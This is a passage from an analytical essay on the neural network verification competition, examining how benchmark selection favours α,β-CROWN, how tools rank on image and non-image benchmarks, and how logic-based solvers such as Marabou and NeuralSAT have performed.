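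In 2022 the team proposed a benchmark based on the image collections CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It dropped the images that PGD could attack successfully and those that plain CROWN could prove robust. According to Müller and colleagues, one of the CIFAR-100 networks classified 40.4% of the test images correctly under attack, and plain CROWN proved robustness for 29.1%. That left about 11 in every 100 images for the benchmark. Plain CROWN could therefore settle about 72% of the images that withstood the attack. The same calculation gives 76% for a larger CIFAR-100 network and 62% for the TinyImageNet network.

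The versions used since 2024 still exclude anything plain CROWN can prove, but the team kept some images with counterexamples (about 18% for CIFAR-100) to help expose false proofs. For the vision transformer benchmark (ViT), it removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images on which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 random restarts. The team warns that ViT may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. This makes ACT's 200 reported proofs on ViT hard to judge.

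The filter removed every property that plain CROWN could prove, and its effect shows in the results of SuperSimple, which tries plain CROWN and then optimised slopes, without splitting. In 2026 SuperSimple proved none of the 200 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark and none of the 200 in TinyImageNet, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. SuperSimple could run these networks, since it found 33 and 35 counterexamples, nearly as many as the best tools. It ran without a GPU, so optimising the slopes may have been too slow for the 100-second limit.

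Rival teams also selected their instances. For oval21, the OVAL team set a perturbation size ε for each image. It looked for the smallest ε at which simple linear bounds could no longer prove robustness and the largest at which an attack still failed, then chose the value two thirds of the way from the first to the second. If the bounds failed from 3/255 and the attack failed up to 6/255, for example, ε was 5/255. The MN-BaB team instead found the smallest change with which an attack could alter the classification, and set ε to at most 70% of it. This procedure does not depend on any verifier, so it is less likely to favour one method of proof. In the other cases, linear bounds helped determine which instances counted as difficult.

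### Sorting instances by the winner's running time

For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make their robustness easier to prove. To measure difficulty, he ran the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, in its standard configuration on 10,000 properties of each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and sorted the properties by running time. The benchmark contains ten properties from each network.

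| α,β-CROWN's running time in the preliminary test | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Not solved in 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts made up 5% of the preliminary runs but 30% of the benchmark. Kaulen included 18 instances because α,β-CROWN had failed on them and none because a rival had failed, so the selection puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage compared with a random sample.

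But he also knew that α,β-CROWN could solve the other 42 within 1,000 seconds, and the selection guaranteed this for no other tool. Any properties of these networks that are easy for a logical solver but too hard for α,β-CROWN could enter the benchmark only among the 18 timeouts. In the contest, α,β-CROWN still solved more of the 60 instances than any other tool. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the best tools, but again proved no properties.

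Kaulen's benchmark has another link to the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues list his university, RWTH Aachen, among the institutions behind the tool, although the tool's 2026 team members were all from the University of Illinois. Kaulen is also an author of a paper on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

### How the filters can favour either side

Excluding the images that plain CROWN can verify removes the easiest cases for bound propagation. Tools then have to search for most of their proofs, which should help solvers that learn from conflicts. NeuralSAT's results are consistent with this. It finished behind PyRAT in the 2026 ranking but proved more properties on CIFAR-100 (104 to 88), TinyImageNet (100 to 75) and Challenging Certified Training (16 to 6). However, Bright, which uses ordinary branch and bound, also proved more than PyRAT on CIFAR-100 (89) and TinyImageNet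 (104), so NeuralSAT's advantage on those two benchmarks may have little to do with learning from conflicts.

The remaining images may still suit α,β-CROWN especially well because of how its team trained the networks. In 2022 the team combined adversarial training, which trains a network to resist attacks, with CROWN-IBP, which rewards a network when bound propagation can prove its answers robust. CROWN-IBP had a weight of 95% or 99%. The team found that CROWN-IBP alone produced networks that even simple interval bounds could verify, which it called "not ideal for competition purposes". Adversarial training alone produced networks that no tool could verify. Interval bounds failed on the networks trained with both objectives, but a strong verifier such as α,β-CROWN could prove more on them than on networks trained with CROWN-IBP alone.

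Many of the properties left after the filter are probably ones that plain CROWN narrowly fails to prove. Slightly tighter bounds or a modest number of splits may be enough to prove them, and α,β-CROWN's developers designed it to provide both. The networks are also very large for an exact solver. The CIFAR-100 networks of 2022 had between 55,460 and 286,820 ReLUs, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network. A simplex-based solver has to represent every undecided ReLU in its linear constraints.

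The filter also magnifies differences between tools that have similar bounds. On CIFAR-100 in 2026, PyRAT proved 69% as many properties as α,β-CROWN. If the benchmark had kept the easy images and both tools could prove all of them, PyRAT would have had about 93% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. This estimate is rough because it takes the share of easy images, 72% of the robust-looking ones, from the network in the 2022 version of the benchmark. But it shows that a 31% gap on selected instances may correspond to a much smaller one on ordinary images.

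The filtered set is better for finding out which method can prove the hardest properties, but an engineer who wants to know how many of a network's answers a tool can certify would be better served by a random sample. The leading tools would look more alike on a random sample.

### The α,β-CROWN team's own benchmarks

The seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team in the 2026 regular track are CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, NN4Sys, SoundnessBench, Yolo (object detection) and LSNC-ReLU (the stability of neural controllers). The team developed NN4Sys with researchers at Northeastern University. The 2022 limit of two benchmarks per team did not stop the team from accumulating seven, because the organisers keep reusing old benchmarks alongside new ones. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were also a single benchmark in 2022 but now count separately, which doubles their combined weight in the total.

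If the team had mainly proposed benchmarks that suit its tool, α,β-CROWN's lead should be larger on these seven than on the other 17. The table splits the official scores into these two groups, calculated from Ladner and colleagues' benchmark tables.

| | Total on the team's 7 | Average | Total on the other 17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 92.0 | 1,700.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 92.3 | 1,632.5 | 96.0 |
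| PyRAT | 380.6 | 54.4 | 1,433.0 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 50.4 | 1,372.6 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN has a higher average on other people's benchmarks, where it got the maximum score every time. Compared with PyRAT, though, it does seem to have a home advantage. Its lead averages about 38 points on its team's benchmarks and 16 on the rest. The lead over NeuralSAT shows a similar pattern, with averages of 42 and 19.

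One unusual benchmark in each group accounts for a large part of PyRAT's deficit. PyRAT scored 10 on LSNC-ReLU and 2.8 on the traffic signs benchmark, which came from a Romanian university. Without these two benchmarks, the average gaps are 29 and 11 points, so the groups still differ. Challenging Certified Training has links to α,β-CROWN, and moving it to the first group for that reason would make the average gaps 40 and 13 points.

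Much of the difference probably arises because the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks contain few easy instances. SuperSimple solved 113 of their 1,006 instances (11%), compared with 61% in the other group, or 48% without the very large safeNLP benchmark. PyRAT scored at least 95 on ten of the 17 outside benchmarks, so it could not trail by much on those. On the other seven it trailed α,β-CROWN by an average of 36 points, almost the same as on the seven that the α,β-CROWN team proposed. Because this comparison uses the outside benchmarks on which PyRAT did worst, it cannot rule out that α,β-CROWN has an advantage on its own team's benchmarks, but it does show that PyRAT also lost heavily on difficult problems from other authors.

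Vibecheck's results are harder to explain if the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks favour only its own tool. Vibecheck was a new tool from another university, yet it scored 2.2 points more than α,β-CROWN on that team's seven benchmarks. This lead depends on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN received a penalty. On the other six, α,β-CROWN was 14.8 points ahead, or about 2.5 per benchmark, compared with an average lead of 4.0 on the 17 benchmarks from other authors. If the seven benchmarks favour anything, they seem to favour the general approach both tools use more than α,β-CROWN itself.

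Other teams gained little from proposing benchmarks. Stanley Bak, one of Vibecheck's developers, helped propose three of the 24 benchmarks, and Vibecheck averaged 96 on those and 95 on the rest. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all three. CORA finished sixth overall but eighth on the benchmark its team proposed. NeuralSAT did better than usual on its own group's benchmark, ReluSplitter, scoring 90 and tying for third. With so few benchmarks per team, these results could easily be due to chance.

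α,β-CROWN would have won in 2026 without its team's benchmarks. On the other 17, the top four tools finish in the same order, and its lead over Vibecheck is 67.5 points, slightly more than the official 65.4. Its lead over PyRAT falls from 530 points to 267, so the team's seven benchmarks, 29% of the total, supply half of that gap. The calculation cannot detect a less direct influence on other authors. Kaulen selected instances by α,β-CROWN's running time, and other authors who try out their proposals on the leading tool may drop the problems it cannot solve.

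## Whether the ranking changes away from image classifiers

Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often tens of thousands of ReLUs, which suits tools that compute bounds quickly and in bulk. Müller and colleagues report that when the carmaker Changan proposed its car-outlining networks in 2022, it pointed out that most verification benchmarks dealt with image classification. If α,β-CROWN won mainly because of image classification benchmarks, other tools should outperform it on networks for aircraft control, databases and power grids.

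### How many benchmarks test image classifiers

In the table, an image-classifier benchmark is one whose networks classify images and whose properties require the class to stay the same when the image changes. The change may affect each pixel separately, or it may slant a handwritten digit, move the camera or make the lighting uneven. The figures cover all scored benchmarks in four editions, including the extended tracks of 2025 and 2026.

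| Year | Scored benchmarks | Image classifiers | Borderline | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 30 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

The organisers speak of 12 benchmarks in 2022, but they scored two versions of one of them separately, which makes 13.

The borderline case in 2022 was Changan's benchmark, whose networks mark the pixels that belong to a car. The property requires them to get at least about 90% of the pixels right. In 2023 it was cGAN, whose networks generate an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. Later editions kept cGAN and added more borderline cases, including two benchmarks on object detection (Yolo and CCTSDB) and one on classifying malware from pictures of program files. They also added SoundnessBench, which consists of synthetic tests,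 and ReluSplitter, which mixes rewritten image classifiers with rewritten ACAS Xu networks. The last two are a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs and Smart Turn, which was used only in 2026. The organisers have published no description of either.

By this count, the share of image classifiers fell from 54% in 2022 to 30% in 2026. If every borderline case counted as an image benchmark, the share would be between 50% and 62% in all four years. Images have therefore been the largest single subject, but many points have always come from benchmarks on other subjects.

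### The 2026 ranking in two groups

The comparison splits the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 into image classifiers and non-image benchmarks. cGAN fits better with the non-image benchmarks because it has only five inputs and its property concerns a distance. The other borderline benchmarks (Yolo, malware, SoundnessBench and ReluSplitter) go with the image classifiers because most of their networks are convolutional and have thousands of inputs.

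That leaves 11 non-image benchmarks: ACAS Xu, cersyve, cGAN, Collins's aircraft maintenance benchmark, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU (the stability of neural controllers), ml4acopf (power grids), NN4Sys (networks inside computer systems), safeNLP, SAT-ReLU (logic formulas turned into networks) and the two-level lattice networks. The totals below come from Ladner and colleagues' benchmark tables.

| | Non-image: total | Average | Solved, of 1,896 | Image: total | Average | Solved, of 1,477 |
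|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,100.0 | 100.0 | 1,894 | 1,243.9 | 95.7 | 1,270 |
| Vibecheck | 1,091.9 | 99.3 | 1,882 | 1,186.8 | 91.3 | 1,226 |
| PyRAT | 925.4 | 84.1 | 1,717 | 888.1 | 68.3 | 962 |
| NeuralSAT | 811.4 | 73.8 | 1,597 | 914.0 | 70.3 | 1,040 |

α,β-CROWN comes first in both groups, and it has the top score on every one of the 11 non-image benchmarks. But its lead over Vibecheck there is only 8 points, compared with 57 on the image benchmarks. Images therefore supplied almost nine tenths of its winning margin, most of it from the traffic signs.

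The narrow lead on the non-image benchmarks is weak evidence of which tool is stronger, because both solved nearly every instance. Of the 1,896 instances, α,β-CROWN left two unsolved and Vibecheck left 14. The tools might differ more on harder problems of the same kinds. On the image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN left 14% of the instances unsolved and Vibecheck left 17%.

NeuralSAT, which learns from conflicts as a SAT solver does, scores higher than PyRAT on the image benchmarks and lower on the others, the opposite of what the critics' argument would predict. Penalties on safeNLP account for much, but not all, of NeuralSAT's deficit on the non-image benchmarks. Without penalties in either group, it would have about 901 points on the non-image benchmarks, still slightly fewer than PyRAT, and 965 on the image benchmarks.

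The ranking changes more further down. CORA, which uses zonotopes and splits inputs and neurons together, is fifth on the non-image benchmarks with 662 points but ninth on the image benchmarks with 393. nnenum, which can analyze a ReLU network exactly and runs on CPUs, earned 384 of its 489 points on non-image benchmarks. Tools like these are more competitive on small networks with few inputs than the official ranking suggests, though neither comes close to α,β-CROWN's total.

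These results don't depend much on how the borderline benchmarks are classified. On the nine benchmarks that strictly count as image classifiers, α,β-CROWN leads Vibecheck by about 70 points, and NeuralSAT leads PyRAT by 31. On the ten that clearly don't, α,β-CROWN still leads Vibecheck by 8. Vibecheck is ahead only on the five borderline benchmarks, by 13 points, and only because α,β-CROWN was penalized on SoundnessBench.

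### The benchmarks that separate the tools

Four of the 11 non-image benchmarks hardly affect the order of the top four tools. All four tools solved every instance of three benchmarks: Collins's benchmark, LinearizeNN and the lattice networks. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT was the only one of the four that failed to solve every instance.

Most of the differences come from LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf and NN4Sys.

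| Instances solved | LSNC-ReLU (of 80) | ml4acopf (of 69) | NN4Sys (of 194) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 80 | 68 | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 80 | 66 | 184 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 40 | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 48 | 121 |
| NNV | 9 | 19 | 31 |

On the non-image benchmarks, PyRAT trails α,β-CROWN by 175 points and NeuralSAT trails it by 289. These three benchmarks account for 147 points of PyRAT's gap and 167 of NeuralSAT's. On the other eight, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both have the maximum of 800 points and PyRAT has 773.

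The teams' votes on which benchmarks count in the main ranking therefore affected the size of α,β-CROWN's lead. In 2025, LSNC-ReLU and ml4acopf were in the extended track, according to Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, both benchmarks got enough votes for the regular track, where they added 131 points to α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT and 129 to its lead over NeuralSAT.

LSNC-ReLU is the most surprising of the three, because its network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. The network combines a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a model of how the drone responds, and a Lyapunov function V. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. If V falls at every step, the drone settles into its target state. Each instance specifies a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, on which the tool must check stability.

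A one-dimensional example illustrates why this can be hard. Let V(x) = |x|, and let the controller move the system from x to 0.9x. V always falls, since

V(0.9x) − V(x) = −0.1|x|.

On the half of the ring where x lies between 0.5 and 1, a tool that bounds the two values of V separately calculates that the new one is at most 0.9 and the old one at least 0.5, so it can't rule out that V rises by as much as 0.4. On a smaller piece [a, b], the proof works only if 0.9b is less than a, so the tool needs seven pieces to cover the range from 0.5 to 1. If six inputs each needed seven pieces, there would be 7⁶ = 117,649 boxes.

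A tool that keeps x in its expressions can compute the difference between 0.9x and x directly and needs no split in this example. In the real benchmark, ReLUs in all three parts of the network add errors to such expressions, and the amount by which V falls may be small. Tight bounds on the difference between the two values are therefore likely to matter more than the size of the network. This can't fully explain PyRAT's result, because its zonotopes also track how values depend on the same inputs, yet it proved none of the 68 true properties.

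α,β-CROWN also has a technique, Clip-and-Verify, that its team has used on this kind of problem since 2025. It discards the part of a subproblem that a bound has already settled. Suppose a tool has to prove h(x) ≤ 0.6 for x between 0 and 1, and its bound is h(x) ≤ 0.3 + 0.5x. The bound proves the property for every x up to 0.6, so the tool only has to search the remaining 40% of the range. Ordinary splitting would cut the range at 0.5 and continue with a larger piece. Under the benchmark's short time limits, such savings could have decided the result, although Vibecheck also solved all 80.

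The difficulty in ml4acopf comes from the sines, cosines and squares in the power-grid equations. Splitting a ReLU at zero turns it into two straight lines and removes the error in its bound. A sine stays curved however often a tool splits it, but each split reduces the error. A straight line joining two points on a sine curve whose inputs differ by w can be off by up to w²/8, so halving the interval cuts the maximum error to a quarter. Only a tool that can split these functions, not just ReLUs, can reduce the error as far as it needs to.

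α,β-CROWN, which can split such functions, was alone in scoring on ml4acopf in 2023, but eight tools scored there in 2026. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 17 properties, PyRAT 34, NeuralSAT 45 and α,β-CROWN 62. About a quarter of the known proofs thus need no splitting at all, and the rest seem to depend on how well a tool handles the curved functions.

NN4Sys contains eleven networks. Two predict where a database has stored a record, four estimate how many records a query will return, and five choose the quality of a video stream. Most of its properties limit the error of a prediction, but some compare two runs of the network and require the larger input to give the larger output. No tool found a counterexample on any of the 194 instances, so the benchmark only tests the ability to prove properties.

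Many of the missing answers seem to be due to tools not supporting some of the networks. The networks for estimating records and choosing video quality have a more complicated structure than the database indexes. nnenum proved 23 properties in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 22 in 2026, which suggests that it could handle the same few networks each time. PyRAT went from 40 proofs in 2023 to 163 in 2026, and NeuralSAT from 83 to 121. These figures measure progress only roughly because the benchmark's networks also changed, but they show that a low score in one year does not necessarily mean the method has a permanent weakness.

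### Input dimension and the choice of splits

The number of inputs is an obvious explanation for the gap between the two groups, because it determines whether a tool can split the input range or has to split neurons. Dividing the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into 16 intervals gives about a million boxes, which a fast tool can check. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 input values in a small colour photograph gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

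PyRAT's developers say that it splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Its results partly fit this. Six of the non-image benchmarks have at most six inputs, and PyRAT averages 97 points on five of them, compared with 68 on the image benchmarks, but it scores only 10 on the sixth, LSNC-ReLU. NeuralSAT similarly averages 96 on the same five and scores no points on LSNC-ReLU. The tools' scores are therefore usually close on problems with few inputs, but such problems are not always easy.

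The control benchmark cersyve has two to six inputs, and its properties cover the whole state space instead of a ring. Its networks are larger than LSNC-ReLU's, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, yet PyRAT solved 11 of the 12 instances and NeuralSAT solved all 12. Tools had more than three times as long per instance on cersyve, which may have helped, but the number of inputs can't account for the difference between the results on the two benchmarks.

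Benchmarks with many inputs don't always separate the tools either. Collins's networks take between 400 and 800 inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them vary in the robustness properties. MetaRoom, a benchmark of classifiers for indoor robots, has 5,376 inputs, but its properties allow the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a tiny angle, so the pixels can't change much. PyRAT and NeuralSAT both scored 99 on MetaRoom, and both got the maximum score on the benchmark of slanted digits, which has 792 inputs.

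A tool's success thus seems to depend on how far the inputs can vary and how tightly the tool can bound the property, as well as on the number of inputs. The competition cannot separate these causes, because teams choose their own splitting rules and can change them for each benchmark. To isolate the effect of splitting inputs rather than neurons, someone would have to run one tool both ways on the same instances.

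### The same comparison in 2022 and 2023

The table uses earlier results to show whether α,β-CROWN's smaller lead on non-image benchmarks is new. For each group of benchmarks, it gives the average scores of α,β-CROWN and the best other tool. Changan's benchmark is grouped with the image benchmarks and cGAN with the non-image ones. The 2023 figures exclude Marabou's unsound results on the vision transformers.

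| Edition and group | α,β-CROWN | Best other tool | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 5 non-image | 95.0 | MN-BaB, 89.1 | 5.9 |
| 2022, 8 image | 100.0 | MN-BaB, 71.5 | 28.5 |
| 2023, 6 non-image | 98.6 | NeuralSAT, 68.1 | 30.5 |
| 2023, 4 image | 100.0 | PyRAT, 52.7 | 47.3 |
| 2026, 11 non-image | 100.0 | Vibecheck, 99.3 | 0.7 |
| 2026, 13 image | 95.7 | Vibecheck, 91.3 | 4.4 |

α,β-CROWN came first in both groups in all three years, and each time its lead was smaller on the non-image benchmarks. The pattern is therefore at least as old as the 2022 edition.

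In 2022 the tools were much closer on the non-image benchmarks than in the overall ranking. α,β-CROWN had or shared the top score on all eight image benchmarks but on only two of the other five. nnenum, running on CPUs, came first on Collins's benchmark and one about probability estimates for dynamical systems. The specialised tool FastBATLLNN won on the lattice networks. On a benchmark of small controllers trained by reinforcement learning, six tools, including Marabou and PeregriNN, scored between 98 and 100. PeregriNN, which searches over ReLU cases using linear programs, earned 355 of its 399 points on the five non-image benchmarks.

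First place on the non-image benchmarks that year depended on NN4Sys, which the α,β-CROWN team had helped to propose. On the other four, MN-BaB had 382 points and α,β-CROWN had 375. But α,β-CROWN had lost 100 raw points on Collins's benchmark because it failed to save the counterexample for a correct answer. Without that penalty, it would have led on those four by about 6 points. Either way, nnenum was close behind with 361.

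The organisers ran ACAS Xu in 2022 but did not count it towards the score. nnenum and α,β-CROWN each proved 139 of its properties, while MN-BaB, the overall runner-up, proved 110. A tool that does very well on large image classifiers can therefore fall behind an exact CPU tool such as nnenum on a network with 300 neurons.

Among tools other than α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT scored highest on the non-image benchmarks in 2023, with 408 points to PyRAT's 375 and Marabou's 346, according to the results of Brix and colleagues. In 2026 PyRAT was ahead of NeuralSAT on the non-image benchmarks, so neither tool has a lasting advantage there.

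ml4acopf and NN4Sys again produced most of the gap. α,β-CROWN led NeuralSAT by 183 points on the six benchmarks, and 157 of them came from these two. On the remaining four (ACAS Xu, cGAN, Collins's benchmark and the lattice networks), α,β-CROWN had 391 points, NeuralSAT 366, PyRAT 354, nnenum 337 and Marabou 328. On small ReLU networks, then, very different methods performed almost equally well in 2023, and α,β-CROWN owed most of its lead to larger or more unusual networks.

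### Queries that need the new format

The four extended-track benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB go furthest beyond the usual robustness question. Each has 50 instances with a limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues do not describe them, but two of the names indicate their subject. In VNN-LIB, "isomorphic" networks have the same structure but different weights, and a monotonic network never lowers its output when an input rises. The other two benchmarks concern adaptive cruise control and Smart Turn. The table gives the total number of proofs and counterexamples for every tool that scored, including n2v, a Python successor to NNV.

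| | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Adaptive cruise control | Smart Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 34 + 16 | 0 + 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 | 0 + 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | 32 + 17 | – |
| CORA | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | – | – |
| NNV | – | 0 + 50 | 18 + 1 | – |
| n2v | – | – | 23 + 16 | – |

α,β-CROWN answered all 200 queries and got the maximum score on each benchmark. The new queries did not change the winner, but they are a weak test of the ability to prove properties. Every instance of the monotonic and Smart Turn benchmarks has a counterexample, so a tool can do well on them without proving anything.

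The isomorphic benchmark is the most informative because it needs many proofs about more than one network. PyRAT proved six more properties there than Vibecheck and finished ahead of it, although PyRAT found none of the four counterexamples. PyRAT's team credits the tool's zonotopes, which can represent relations between several inputs and networks.

A zonotope can bound the difference between two networks' outputs more tightly than separate ranges can. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one network computes 2x, and the other computes 1.9x. Bounding each output separately gives [0.8, 1.2] and [0.76, 1.14], which allow a difference of up to 0.44. A zonotope writes x as 0.5 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1, and uses the same e in both networks. The difference is then 0.05 + 0.01e, which is at most 0.06. Linear bounds can achieve the same if the tool passes them through both networks together.

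In the cruise control results, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances and found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. Each of those two tools therefore reported a counterexample on at least one instance that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. The 2026 rules allow such conflicts, and no tool received a penalty. If a counterexample's output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run the network, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Such a case is probably so close to the boundary that rounding decides the answer.

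No tool built on conflict learning scored on any of these benchmarks. NeuralSAT's team entered only the regular track, and Marabou did not compete. Roy and colleagues argued that the new format would let a logical solver reuse a contradiction found in one copy of a network when it searches another. But even the isomorphic networks have different weights, so a solver could not simply carry contradictions from one to another. A fair test would need instances with several identical copies and a logical solver that can read them.

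## How solvers built on logical search have fared

Marabou (the successor to Reluplex) and NeuralSAT are the two competitors that follow the SMT tradition. They competed against each other in only two editions. The table gives each tool's place and, in brackets, its total score as a share of α,β-CROWN's. The 2023 figures leave out Marabou's unsound results on the vision transformers.

| Year | Marabou | NeuralSAT |
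|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5th (43%) | – |
| 2022 | 7th (29%) | – |
| 2023 | 4th (50%) | 3rd (55%) |
| 2024, original ranking | 3rd (63%) | 8th (0%) |
| 2025 | – | 2nd (91%) |
| 2026 | – | 4th (74%) |

According to the NeuralSAT project page, the corrected results for 2024 moved the tool from last place to second. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer also report second place for that year in *NeuralSAT*. Marabou would then have been fourth, unless the corrections also moved it ahead of PyRAT, which had led it by 250 points.

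### Marabou, 2021 to 2024

Marabou already combined several methods in 2021. It first computed bounds with DeepPoly, which Bak and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to plain CROWN. It then split its processors between two complete methods, Gurobi on a mixed-integer version of the problem and a new procedure that the team had not yet published. Marabou still included Reluplex, but neither of these methods was plain Reluplex.

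With this setup, Marabou entered seven of the eight scored benchmarks. It came third on ACAS Xu, ahead of α,β-CROWN, because it earned more bonus points for speed, although it settled two fewer instances. It fell behind on larger networks. Leaving out ACAS Xu and Verivital, where it gave 26 wrong answers, Marabou proved 97 properties on the benchmarks it entered, while α,β-CROWN proved 180. The penalties for wrong answers did not affect its overall place, since without them its total would have risen from 339 to about 387, still far below the fourth-place tool's 582.

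Marabou lost some points by missing counterexamples rather than by failing to prove properties. On the benchmark its own team had proposed, almost every property that any tool settled was false. Marabou found 29 counterexamples and OVAL found 53, so Marabou mainly needed a better attack for finding counterexamples.

In 2022 Marabou ran on the 64-CPU machine but entered only six benchmarks. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, later ran the 2021 and 2022 versions on the same computer with a limit of 15 minutes per instance. On ACAS Xu the older version proved 138 properties, one fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN, while the newer version proved 97. Because the two versions differed so much, either one's result is better evidence about that release than about logical search.

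Marabou entered nine of the ten scored benchmarks in 2023, and it ran on a CPU machine both that year and in 2024. Its total score, as a percentage of α,β-CROWN's, was highest in 2024, the last year it competed. This is weak evidence that Marabou was catching up, because the benchmarks changed from year to year, but the results do not suggest a steady decline.

Kaulen and colleagues do not include Marabou in their list of seven tools for 2025. They mention that an eighth team withdrew during the evaluation, but the list does not link that team to Marabou. Ladner and colleagues do not list Marabou for 2026 either, and give no reason for its absence. Haoze Wu, a member of the 2021 Marabou team, still helped write both reports, and the organisers kept using the Marabou team's benchmark of slanted digits.

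Marabou's record is also an incomplete test of the logical approach because, according to Duong and colleagues, Marabou does not learn clauses from conflicts. They trace this to Reluplex, which handles the ReLU cases inside its arithmetic solver. This leaves the propositional part of the solver with little to learn from, so clause learning, which did most to make SAT solvers scale, goes largely unused.

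### How NeuralSAT works

NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a Boolean variable that is true when the ReLU is active, then searches for a consistent set of values for these variables.

On the small network h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with the property h(x) ≤ 0.6, the solver might first guess that the first ReLU is inactive. That case contains no counterexample, so the solver records the clause "the first ReLU is active". The clause forces the active case, which also contains no counterexample. The solver has no guess left to undo, so it returns UNSAT.

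Branch and bound would examine the same two cases, so learning saves nothing here. It helps when a contradiction depends on only a few of the guesses before it. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the solver already knows four facts:

- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
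- Neurons 3 and 4 are never both active.

The solver's third guess made neuron 5 inactive, and its sixth makes neuron 1 active. The first three facts then imply that neurons 3 and 4 are both active, which contradicts the last fact. The solver therefore learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". It returns to the third guess and immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. The fourth and fifth guesses played no part in the contradiction, so the solver will not reach it again when it tries other values for them.

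Duong and colleagues illustrate the potential savings with a network of 62,464 neurons, on which the learned clauses involved 16 neurons on average. A clause of that length rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, or only one in 65,536 of the total. Branch and bound rules out just as many whenever it closes a subproblem after 16 splits, so a learned clause saves extra work only if it is shorter than the chain of splits that produced it.

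Most of NeuralSAT's other parts come from numerical tools. It uses the LiRPA bounding library from the α,β-CROWN team and runs it on a GPU for large benchmarks. It uses the FSB rule, which OVAL used in 2021, to choose which neuron to split. It runs gradient-based attacks before the main search, splits the inputs on small problems, and calls Gurobi to check whether a case's linear constraints are consistent.

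The search has also moved closer to branch and bound. NeuralSAT's original algorithm followed one branch at a time and backtracked after a conflict. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented an extension, VeriStable, that processes many branches in parallel. When VeriStable splits a neuron, it adds both halves to the pool of branches to process. A contradiction in one half still produces a clause, but the solver no longer needs that clause to direct it to the other half, because that half is already in the pool. Brix and colleagues note that NeuralSAT itself gained a parallel search after the 2023 competition.

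VeriStable also uses linear programming to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons during the search. In one example, a neuron's range shrinks from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9], so the neuron must be active and needs no split. With these additions and a restart rule, VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT already learned clauses, so clause learning alone cannot explain the gain.

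### What NeuralSAT's places are evidence for

The case for logical search starts with the 2025 competition, where NeuralSAT, a solver built around conflict learning, proved 1,382 properties. It came close to the winner, α,β-CROWN, which proved 1,493, and beat PyRAT, a strong branch and bound tool that came third with 1,074, though PyRAT had no GPU that year. The result shows at least that a tool that organises its search like a SAT solver can compete on large networks.

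The same result also supports the case for numerical bounding, because NeuralSAT's SAT-style search reached second place only with GPU bounds from the winner's library. Marabou, which had weaker bounds and no GPU, never came close to 91% of the winner's total. On this reading, NeuralSAT is a good branch-and-bound tool with some extra bookkeeping.

NeuralSAT's fall to fourth place in 2026 is weak evidence about logical search. Ladner and colleagues list the same version of its code as the year before, so the search had probably not changed. Vibecheck was new, PyRAT had moved to a GPU machine, the number of regular benchmarks had risen by eight, and NeuralSAT's penalties rose from 5 to 94.

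An ablation, an experiment that switches off one component at a time, could separate the two explanations. Duong and colleagues ran one on 60 difficult robustness properties of image classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They had removed problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. They switched off the restart rule, which made NeuralSAT abandon its current guesses after 300 branches or 50 seconds, up to three times, while keeping the clauses it had learned.

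NeuralSAT proved 58 of the properties with restarts and 38 without them, using the same bounds in both cases. MN-BaB, a leading branch and bound tool that does not learn clauses, proved 47. Restarts, a technique borrowed from SAT solvers, therefore moved NeuralSAT ahead of MN-BaB, which is the best evidence that the logical part of the solver matters.

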